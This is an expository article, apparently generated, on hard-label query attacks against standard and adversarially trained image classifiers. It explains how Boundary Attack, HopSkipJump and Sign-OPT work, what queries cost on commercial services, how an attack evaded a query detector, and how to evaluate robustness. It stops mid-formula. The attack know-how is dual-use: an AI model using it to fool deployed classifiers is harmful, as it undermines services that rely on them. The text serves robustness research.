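# Adversarially trained and standard image classifiers under hard-label query attacks

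## What adversarial training changes and what a label-only attack can measure

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives each picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on images altered to make it fail.

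In a hard-label attack, the attacker searches for adversarial images without seeing the network's weights or confidence. They submit an image, read the label the network returns, and use it to decide what to submit next. Researchers use these attacks to estimate what an outsider could do to a commercial service and to test how robust a network is. A failed attack is hard to interpret because there may be no adversarial image near the original, or the attacker may have run out of queries before finding one. Any comparison of a standard network (one trained only on ordinary images) with an adversarially trained one has to distinguish between these explanations.

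### Measuring a change to an image

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to these values.

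Two measures of a perturbation's size are common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. The perturbation limit ε is the largest size that still counts as a success for the attacker. With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, each colour value may change by at most 8 on its 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 values may change at once.

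A value of ε is meaningful only with its norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by exactly 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, so a perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can be more than three times the ℓ2 limit. These limits are meant to be small enough that the true class of the image should not change. Much larger limits would make the test pointless, because an attacker who may change every value by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

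Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to either norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept this objection in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) but defend the norms as a minimum test, because a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ so that the loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y, is small on average over the training images x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the target. Their objective makes the loss small on the worst image within the limit:

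$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within ε of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm it then moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction, and clips any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit. In symbols, with Π for the clipping,

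$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 training used seven steps of 2 levels each, within a limit of 8 levels. After the last step, the training procedure updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image, then repeats the process with the next batch.

Because the inner step is approximate, the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust. For experimental evidence of robustness, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Another gradient method is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, although an isolated high-loss point that gradients do not lead to could still exist.

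Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes. In standard training, the boundary only has to separate the training images by class. In adversarial training, it must also stay outside a small box around each image, so its shape is more complicated and takes a larger network to represent. A hard-label attacker can still query the network in the same way, but must move an image farther to cross the boundary.

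Adversarial training already had a large effect in the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a standard network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained version classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest PGD attack they tried. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture with standard training reached 95.2% on clean images.

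Progress since then has been steady but incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard at ε = 8/255. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the common reference. The most robust network reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. On clean images, the robust networks are still less accurate than standard ones of matching architecture, by 7.59 percentage points on average.

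### What each attacker sees

A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, as PGD requires. A score-based attacker submits images and sees the probability or confidence of each class, while a hard-label attacker sees only the top class. *GuidedRay* (2026) formalizes the hard-label setting by requiring the attacker to produce a misclassified image within ε using at most Q queries, the query budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, as in *GuidedRay*, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

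For a CIFAR-10 image, one gradient computation gives a white-box attacker 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. One query gives a score-based attacker up to ten numbers. An untargeted hard-label attacker learns only whether the label is still correct.

Single facts of this kind can still measure a distance. Suppose the attacker already has some misclassified picture and draws a straight line from the original to it. Querying the midpoint shows which half of the line contains a switch of label, and ten such queries locate the switch to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This gives the boundary distance in one direction (or an overestimate, if the line crosses the boundary more than once). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write it as

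$$g(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : f(x + r v) \neq y \,\}$$

where f is the network's labelling rule and v is the direction. The hard part is finding a direction in which g is small, among the directions of a 3,072-dimensional space, and here the various hard-label attacks part ways.

Rescaling a network's scores can mislead a gradient attack but not a hard-label attack, which never uses the scores. Multiplying every score by the same large constant leaves each label unchanged, but it can shrink the gradient of the usual loss until the computer rounds it to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial images exist nearby. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, documented it on a published CIFAR-10 defence, whose accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual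 loss but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

### Why the number of queries matters

Early label-only attacks were too expensive to be much of a threat. At ε = 0.05, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image to make a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, assign a chosen wrong label. At the commercial price they quoted, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, attacking one image would cost roughly $6,500. Later attacks work with hundreds or thousands of queries, and Liu and colleagues are particularly interested in budgets below 100 queries.

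Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* currently lists $4.50 per 1,000 predictions after the first 1,000 in a month, so 5,000 queries against one image cost about $18. Large multimodal models cost less per image query. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts 121 queries at between $0.15 and $0.21, depending on the model. Anyone with a strong reason to fool a classifier once can afford this. The cost rises when an attacker has many images or a researcher wants a reliable average. Testing 1,000 images at 5,000 queries each would cost about $22,500 at the Google price.

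Services also limit how fast an attacker can send queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) cited a limit of 1,800 requests per minute at Google, and Google Cloud lists the same figure for Product Search today. At one image per request, 5,000 queries take under three minutes, so the test of 1,000 images takes about 46 hours. Chen and colleagues add that an operator may treat a burst of nearly identical images as fraud and block the sender. Liu and colleagues report that their attack evaded one such detector, Blacklight, every time, so this protection is not dependable.

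Liu and colleagues cite privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices as reasons for a service to return only labels. Of the three attackers, the hard-label attacker with a small query budget is the most realistic, but its failure reveals the least about the network.

### Two ways to report a result

Some experiments fix ε in advance and count how often the attack succeeds within it. Others let the attack shrink its perturbation until the query budget runs out and report the smallest size found, usually as a mean or median over many images. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call these "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations, respectively.

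The second kind of result also gives the first if the researchers keep the smallest perturbation for every image. The attack success rate at any ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is no larger than ε, so they can plot the rate for all values of ε. A published median leaves out most of this information. If a network's median perturbation is 10/255, the success rate at 8/255 must be below 50%, but it could be 5% or 45%. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can reverse as ε changes, so a comparison at one ε may be misleading.

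They also plot accuracy against the number of queries or steps. Suppose one network loses all its accuracy after 10 steps of an attack and another after 100. Both have zero accuracy at the end of the test, but the second resisted the attack for longer. A hard-label result at a small query budget reflects both this resistance to search and robustness itself, which is the absence of adversarial images within ε.

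Studies with a fixed ε also differ in what they count. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate leaves out images that the network got wrong from the beginning. Let N be the number of test images, M the number classified correctly at first, and K the number of those that the attack turns into errors. The success rate is K/M, and if an image that starts out wrong stays wrong, robust accuracy is

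$$\frac{M-K}{N} = \frac{M}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{M}\right) = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

If a network correctly classifies 8,700 of 10,000 test images, its clean accuracy is 87%. An attack with a 40% success rate breaks 3,480 of those 8,700, which leaves 5,220 and a robust accuracy of 52.2%. Subtracting 40% from 100% would give 60%, nearly eight points too high. The success rate can also be calculated from the two accuracies. Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which corresponds to an AutoAttack success rate of 49.5%. A hard-label attack that matches AutoAttack on this network will therefore have a success rate near 50%, and its failures on the other half reflect the network as much as the attack.

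### Why every attack gives an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within ε causes an error. Computing it exactly is intractable for realistic networks, but accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on it, because the attack can miss perturbations that cause errors.

Suppose a deterministic network is tested on N images, with perturbations limited to size ε in a fixed norm. Let R be the set of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, so that true robust accuracy is |R|/N. Let A be the set of images it still classifies correctly after a given attack that respects the limit. The network classifies an image in R correctly whichever permitted perturbation the attack chooses, so every image in R is also in A. Accuracy under the attack, |A|/N, is therefore at least |R|/N.

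Certification works from the other side. A certification method tries to prove, image by image, that no permitted perturbation causes an error. Let C be the set of images for which it succeeds. If the proofs are correct, every image in C belongs to R, and

$$\frac{|C|}{N} \;\le\; \frac{|R|}{N} \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{N}$$

The argument holds regardless of how the attack works or how many queries it makes. When two attacks meet these conditions on the same network and images, the lower robust accuracy is always the better estimate. Combining attacks, and counting an image as broken if any of them breaks it, can only tighten the bound. However, the argument does not establish how far the measured robust accuracy is from the true one. An attack that gives up immediately yields a measured robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy.

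The certified lower bound on robust accuracy is occasionally close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32% and found 93.96% with AutoAttack, which leaves 64 of 10,000 images undecided. AutoAttack's score-based attack alone lowered accuracy to 93.97%, while its two attacks derived from PGD lowered it only to 95.32% and 94.88%. Most CIFAR-10 networks have no such close pair of bounds. Croce and colleagues observe that certified accuracy is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification, and their leaderboard lists only upper bounds.

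The MNIST case also shows that more access does not automatically give a lower robustness figure. The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible hard-label attack, because a white-box attacker can run any hard-label attack on a private copy of the network. But a particular white-box attack can fail where an attacker with less access succeeds. Carlini and colleagues treat such a reversal as strong evidence of gradient masking, and therefore recommend including at least one hard-label attack in every evaluation.

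The bound holds for the images tested, but sampling error can break it for the larger population that researchers often want to know about. With n randomly chosen images and a measured share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near p = 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for 10,000 images, 3 for 1,000 and 10 for 100, so a result from a small sample can fall below the true population figure by chance. Certificates have the same limitation, since they cover only the images checked.

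Randomised classifiers are the other exception. Some defences add fresh noise to every query, so the same image can receive different labels. The proof above then fails, because whether the network labels an image correctly is no longer a fixed fact. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show how this helps an attacker who resubmits one image N times. If the network is right with probability p on each query, it is right on all of them with probability pᴺ, which is about 37% for p = 0.99 and N = 100. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker. Croce and Hein average over five runs for randomised networks, which the RobustBench leaderboard excludes.

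### Robustness gain

Studies that report the smallest perturbation needed to fool a network allow a direct comparison of adversarial and standard training. Robustness gain is the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the perturbation needed to fool the standard one. Both measurements must use the same attack, norm, query budget and choice of mean or median. If an attack needs a median ℓ2 perturbation of 2.0 on the adversarially trained network and 0.5 on the standard one, the gain is 4.

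The upper-bound argument does not carry over to this ratio. Each perturbation that an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so the attack overestimates both distances. Write the overestimates as factors c_adv for the adversarially trained network and c_std for the standard one. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} \times \frac{c_{\text{adv}}}{c_{\text{std}}}$$

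If the attack overestimates both networks' distances by the same factor, the measured gain is unchanged. In the example, suppose the true distances are 2.0 for the adversarially trained network and 0.5 for the standard one, a gain of 4. If a small query budget leaves the attacker at 3.0 and 1.5, both networks look more robust than they are, but the measured gain drops to 2. If the attack instead stalls mainly on the adversarially trained network, at 6.0 against 0.75, the measured gain rises to 8.

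## Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on standard networks and a robust MNIST model

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it toward the original, whereas PGD starts near the original. How fast the attacker's overestimate shrinks depends on how they use each label. Boundary Attack tries random moves and keeps the ones that leave the image misclassified. HopSkipJump combines a hundred or more labels to estimate which way the decision boundary faces.

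### A random walk along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on large networks and natural photographs. In the untargeted version, the attacker starts from a picture of pure noise, drawing every colour value at random and redrawing if the network returns the original label.

The attacker begins each round by adding a random perturbation to the picture, scaled to a small fraction of the picture's current distance from the original and adjusted so that this distance stays the same. If the network still misclassifies the picture, the attacker moves it slightly toward the original and queries again. The attacker keeps the new picture if its label is still wrong and otherwise returns to an earlier one.

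The attacker adjusts both step lengths during the attack. A flat surface through the centre of a small sphere cuts it in half, so near a flat stretch of boundary about half of all sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. The attacker lengthens the sideways steps if half or more do, and shortens them if far fewer do, because the steps are then too long for the boundary to be roughly flat over that distance. A similar rule sets the inward step, which has to shrink as the picture nears the original. The attack has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

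With enough queries, the Boundary Attack matched the white-box attacks of the time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small standard network, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per colour value. The medians for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two white-box methods that look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, were 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the Boundary Attack figure corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.13.

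On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to find a perturbation too faint for a person to notice than it does to converge fully. Convergence also doesn't guarantee the best result, since ten runs on one image ended at two different solutions, though at similar distances from the original.

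Brendel and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The distilled networks have vanishing gradients, and a one-step gradient attack failed completely on them. Boundary Attack succeeded, with a median squared perturbation of 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST against 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the standard network, and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ against 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10. Before squaring, the median perturbations for the distilled networks were 1.08 times as large on MNIST and 1.5 times as large on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore had some effect on CIFAR-10, but far less than the gradient attack's failure suggested.

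### How HopSkipJump uses the labels

A rejected move in Boundary Attack uses a query without moving the attacker, but its label is still informative. If a small move u from a point on the boundary leads back to the correct class, the opposite move −u probably leads away from it. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use this discarded information. According to *SurFree* (2021), all the ingredients of this idea appear in the literature on image watermark attacks from 1997 on, and one of those attacks is very similar to HopSkipJump.

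For an untargeted attack, the attacker blends the original image with more and more noise until the label changes. Each round then starts with a binary search between the misclassified image and the original, which stops when the remaining interval is a fraction θ of the whole. With d colour values per image, θ is d^(−3/2) for the ℓ2 version and d^(−2) for the ℓ∞ version. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the search takes 18 queries for ℓ2 and 24 for ℓ∞.

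The binary search must be this precise because the next stage uses tiny probes. The attacker adds random perturbations to the boundary point, each 1/d as long as the current distance from the original. Most of a random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, so a probe typically moves toward or away from it by about d^(−3/2) of that distance. If the search stopped much farther from the boundary, nearly all the probes would return the same label and give the attacker no useful information.

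In round t the attacker sends B = 100√t probes. Let u_b be the direction of probe b, and let φ_b be +1 if the network misclassifies the probe and −1 if it does not. The estimated direction is the average

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi_b\,u_b$$

In practice, Chen and colleagues first subtract the mean label from each φ_b. The binary search always stops slightly on the misclassified side, which makes the labels uneven, and subtracting the mean reduces the resulting noise.

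The attacker then moves the picture along v, away from the correct class. The first step length is the picture's current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the network misclassifies the result. The next round's binary search brings the picture back to the boundary, usually closer to the original than before. In the ℓ∞ version, every colour value moves by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in v, and the binary search lowers the limit on the largest change.

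Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure converges when the attacker knows the exact gradient. It converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle, which need not be the nearest boundary point. The proof also requires steps that shrink slightly faster than under the 1/√t rule that Chen and colleagues use in practice.

Wrong labels do more damage to HopSkipJump than to a random walk, because one error can send the binary search to the wrong place. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) changed 5% of the labels at random on MNIST, and HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale. The calculations below assume a deterministic network.

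### What a query budget buys

Probes account for most of the queries. After T rounds the attacker has sent

$$100\left(\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{2}+\dots+\sqrt{T}\right)$$

of them. Five rounds take 838 probes, and a sixth would bring the total to 1,083. In the ℓ2 version on CIFAR-10, five rounds also need six binary searches (including a final one) and at least five trial moves, for a total of about 951 queries. A budget of 1,000 therefore pays for five moves, with some 50 queries left over for finding a starting picture. At 10,000 queries the probes alone would allow 27 moves, and the binary searches reduce this to 26. Ten times the budget buys only about five times as many moves, because later rounds use more probes.

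The accuracy of each move depends on the number of probes and the size of the image. Suppose the boundary is flat near the current image, and let n be the unit normal to the boundary, pointing into the misclassified side. A probe u then has label +1 exactly when u·n is positive. Multiplying each probe by its label reverses those with negative u·n, so every probe contributes |u·n| in the direction of n. Each component of a random unit vector in d dimensions is approximately normal with variance 1/d, so the average contribution is about √(2/(πd)).

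The rest of each probe is perpendicular to n and has a length close to 1. These remainders point in random directions, so averaging B of them leaves a vector of length about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between v and n is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)+1/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi d/(2B)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}\quad\text{when } B \ll d$$

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for noisy labels. Without noise, it reduces to this one with d − 1 in place of d.

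With 100 probes, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14 on CIFAR-10, an angle of about 82°. On ImageNet, at the usual 150,528 values per image, it is 0.02, or about 89°. For the ℓ∞ version, which uses only the signs of the estimate, a cosine of 0.14 means that about 56% of the colour values move the right way if all entries of the true gradient are of similar size, compared with 50% for random guessing. The expected cosine rises as the attack goes on, reaching 0.31 by round 26 on CIFAR-10.

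Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, also get a cosine of 0.02 for ImageNet. They propose drawing the probes from a smaller set of patterns, such as smooth or low-frequency ones. In one of their examples, the set has a sixteenth of the dimensions but keeps half the length of the gradient. Their formula then doubles the cosine to 0.04, although they put it at about 0.06.

Even a poor direction helps, because the binary search that follows also shrinks the sideways error. Let h be the true distance from the original to a flat boundary and D the size of the current perturbation. A move of length s with cosine c takes the picture a distance sc beyond the boundary and adds a sideways error of s√(1 − c²). Pulling the picture back toward the original multiplies every sideways offset by h/(h + sc). If the new error is perpendicular to the existing offset, as a random direction nearly always is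 in a high-dimensional space, the new perturbation D′ satisfies

$$D'^2 = h^2 + \left(\frac{h}{h+sc}\right)^2\left(D^2-h^2+s^2(1-c^2)\right)$$

If a CIFAR-10 attack starts with a perturbation ten times larger than necessary (D = 10h), the first move reduces it to 5.9h. The perturbation falls to 2.6h after five moves (about 1,000 queries) and to 1.24h after 26 moves (about 10,000 queries). The starting point makes little difference, since the first move reduces a perturbation of 100h to 9.3h. Even in this idealised case, the perturbation after 1,000 queries is more than twice the smallest one that exists.

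### A standard CIFAR-10 network

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks in 2019 on a 20-layer ResNet with standard training, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly. The table shows the median perturbation size for untargeted attacks, on a 0–1 colour scale.

| Attack and norm | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
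| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ perturbation is below the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) at 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack's is still more than three times the limit at 5,000. The ℓ∞ comparison is somewhat unfair to Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues designed to minimise ℓ2 distance. In ℓ2, Boundary Attack's median perturbation is five times HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries and twice as large at 20,000.

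Boundary Attack makes most of its progress late. Its median ℓ∞ perturbation falls by only 17% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but by 20,000 queries it is less than a fifth of its 5,000-query value. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 queries would see a nearly flat curve and might conclude that the attack had converged.

With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 for about 70% of the images. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. Very few of the other 30% are likely to be robust. When Mądry and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at the same limit on two other standard ResNets, accuracy fell to 0.8% and 3.5%. A hard-label test with 1,000 queries can therefore make a standard network look substantially robust when it has almost no robustness.

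These figures also show that the flat-boundary calculation is optimistic. HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation fell by a factor of 4.3 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. In the calculation, the perturbation after five moves is already less than three times the smallest possible, so later moves could not reduce it by that much. Real boundaries bend, and the attacker must also keep every colour value within its valid range.

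Architecture mattered little. On a 121-layer DenseNet, HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ medians were 0.017, 0.007 and 0.004. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that with a larger budget of 5,000 to 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached distances comparable to those of two white-box attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated gradient-sign steps much as PGD does. On ImageNet's larger images, HopSkipJump had not converged even after 25,000 queries.

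### The adversarially trained MNIST network

Chen and colleagues tested defences on MNIST, where adversarial training works best. On a standard MNIST network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.235 after 1,000 queries and 0.136 after 20,000. The usual limit for this dataset is ε = 0.3, so 1,000 queries were enough to make the network misclassify more than half of the images.

The adversarially trained network came from Mądry and colleagues and has essentially the same architecture as the standard network, with two convolutional layers and one large dense layer. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images at ε = 0.3, even with 50,000 queries, so the median perturbation must exceed 0.3. If the standard network's median at 50,000 queries is no higher than its 0.136 at 20,000, adversarial training increased the median perturbation by a factor of at least 2.2. Defensive distillation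 gave much less protection. At the same limit, HopSkipJump broke 86% of images on a distilled network with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

BIM broke 7.4% of images on the adversarially trained network, fewer than HopSkipJump did with 50,000 queries and about as many as it did with 1,000. Chen and colleagues convert HopSkipJump's 11.0% success rate to a robust accuracy of 87.58%, which implies a clean accuracy of 98.4%. The same conversion gives a robust accuracy of about 91.1% under BIM. HopSkipJump is the only label-only attack with a result here, because Boundary Attack did not work for minimising ℓ∞ distance.

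A white-box attacker could also run HopSkipJump, so the difference of 3.6 percentage points in success rate reflects a weakness of BIM as Chen and colleagues ran it. One likely cause is that a single gradient search can stop at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under one 40-step run of PGD, 91.8% under one 100-step run, and 89.3% under 100-step runs with 20 random restarts. The attacker had the same knowledge of the network in all three cases, so the additional errors came from the extra computation.

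The network's first layer also makes gradients less useful. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had left only 3 of its 32 filters in use, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter responds to a pixel only when its brightness passes a threshold. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that, in one version of the network, the threshold is about 0.3 for two of the filters and about 0.7 for the third.

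An attacker limited to ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which has no effect on the filters, so the network is robust to changes in that pixel. The same attacker can raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, past the lower threshold, which can affect the label. But every value from 0.1 to 0.3 produces the same output, so the gradient at the start is zero and gives a gradient attack no information about how to change the pixel. The network therefore has gradient masking as well as real robustness. HopSkipJump may avoid part of this problem because it starts from a noisy image in which many dark pixels are already above the threshold.

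The evidence for masking is stronger in the ℓ2 norm, for which Mądry and colleagues had not trained the network. PGD could not find adversarial images even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, which is large enough to change which digit a person sees. Under PGD, the network even appeared more robust in ℓ2 than one trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Boundary Attack, with 2,000 steps, showed that the network was much more fragile, although still more robust than a standard one. In two examples from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, label-only attacks found errors in directions perpendicular to those PGD had explored.

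It is less certain whether the threshold filters cause the masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that such filters and weakness to gradient-free attacks often occur together, but finds no consistent relation between the number of filters and whether masking occurs. Some networks with more of these filters resisted label-only attacks better than networks with fewer.

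### Later attacks on the same network

In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the network and invited attacks on it at ε = 0.3. Their leaderboard of white-box attacks covers all 10,000 test images and stopped taking entries in May 2022. The table below combines some of the leaderboard's results with HopSkipJump's and one from 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Robust accuracy |
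|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | weights | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 restarts | weights | 89.62% |
| Consensus-based optimization, 1,000,000 queries | class scores | 88.53% |
| Square Attack, 1,000,000 queries | class scores | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | weights | 88.00% |
| HopSkipJump, 50,000 queries | labels | 87.58% |

The 2026 result comes from *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, by Roith, Bungert and Wacker. Their method keeps a group of trial images and repeatedly moves them toward a weighted average that gives the most weight to the images closest to causing an error. It used a million queries per image, spread over five runs. Roith and colleagues present the result as a gradient-free method beating gradient-based ones, which is true for PGD with 50 restarts but not for Guided Local Attack. Their method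 uses the network's scores, as does Square Attack, the score-based member of AutoAttack, so neither is a hard-label attack.

The table does not show that HopSkipJump is the strongest attack, although its figure is the lowest. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 MNIST images in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, far more than the 0.42 points between HopSkipJump and Guided Local Attack. In a sample of that size, success rates of 11.0% and 10.6% differ by only four images. The two attacks may also have been tested on different networks, because the challenge released two adversarially trained networks with different random initialisations. Its leaderboard covers one of them, and Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as publicly available.

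With those reservations, the hard-label figure from 2019 is about as low as any that white-box and score-based attacks have achieved since. BIM's 7.4% overstated the network's robustness by roughly three percentage points.

However, MNIST is unusually easy for HopSkipJump. An image has only 784 values, and 50,000 queries allow about 80 moves. The last rounds use almost 900 probes each, which gives an expected cosine of 0.65 on a flat boundary. The same number of probes would give 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet.

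## Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS against the same robust CIFAR-10 networks

HopSkipJump keeps a misclassified image and moves it along the decision boundary. In ray-search attacks such as OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS, the attacker picks a direction v from the original image x, measures the distance g(v) to the boundary along v, and looks for a direction in which that distance is smaller. These three attacks differ in how they use their queries. The choice of attack matters far more on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one.

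### Measuring distances instead of labels

Nearly every small change to an image leaves its label unchanged, so labels alone give an attacker little guidance. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the distance from the image to the decision boundary along a given direction usually changes only slightly when the direction does, even for classifiers with discontinuous outputs, such as decision trees. An attacker can therefore minimise this distance with standard methods for functions whose gradient is unknown.

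OPT first measures the distance to the decision boundary along a direction v by stepping outward until the label changes, then running a binary search within the last step. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so OPT starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two queries, then runs another binary search.

To learn which way to turn, the attacker adds a small random vector u to the direction and measures the distance again:

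$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(v+\beta u)-g(v)}{\beta}\,u, \qquad \beta = 0.005$$

If the distance grows, the estimate points along u, and the attacker steps in the opposite direction. An estimate from one random vector is very noisy, so OPT averages 20 estimates and then tries several step lengths.

The distance measurements use most of the queries. If each takes ten queries, one averaged estimate takes 200. Against a small standard network on 100 CIFAR-10 images, OPT reached an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.205 after about 41,000 queries per image and 0.145 after about 134,000. Boundary Attack needed 220,000 queries to reach 0.150.

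### One query per random direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, replaced each of these measurements with a single query. The attacker submits the image that lies in the new direction at the old distance:

$$x + g(v)\,\frac{v+\beta u}{\|v+\beta u\|}$$

The attacker records +1 if the network still labels the perturbed image correctly, which means the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and −1 if the label is wrong, which means it is closer. Sign-OPT multiplies each random vector by its recorded sign, averages 200 of the results, and turns the direction against that average. A binary search then measures the new distance. Because the attack first uses queries to pick the best of 100 random starting directions, a limit of 1,000 queries allows at most four turns.

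Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how accurate the average is. For q random vectors at right angles to one another, in an image with d values, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is

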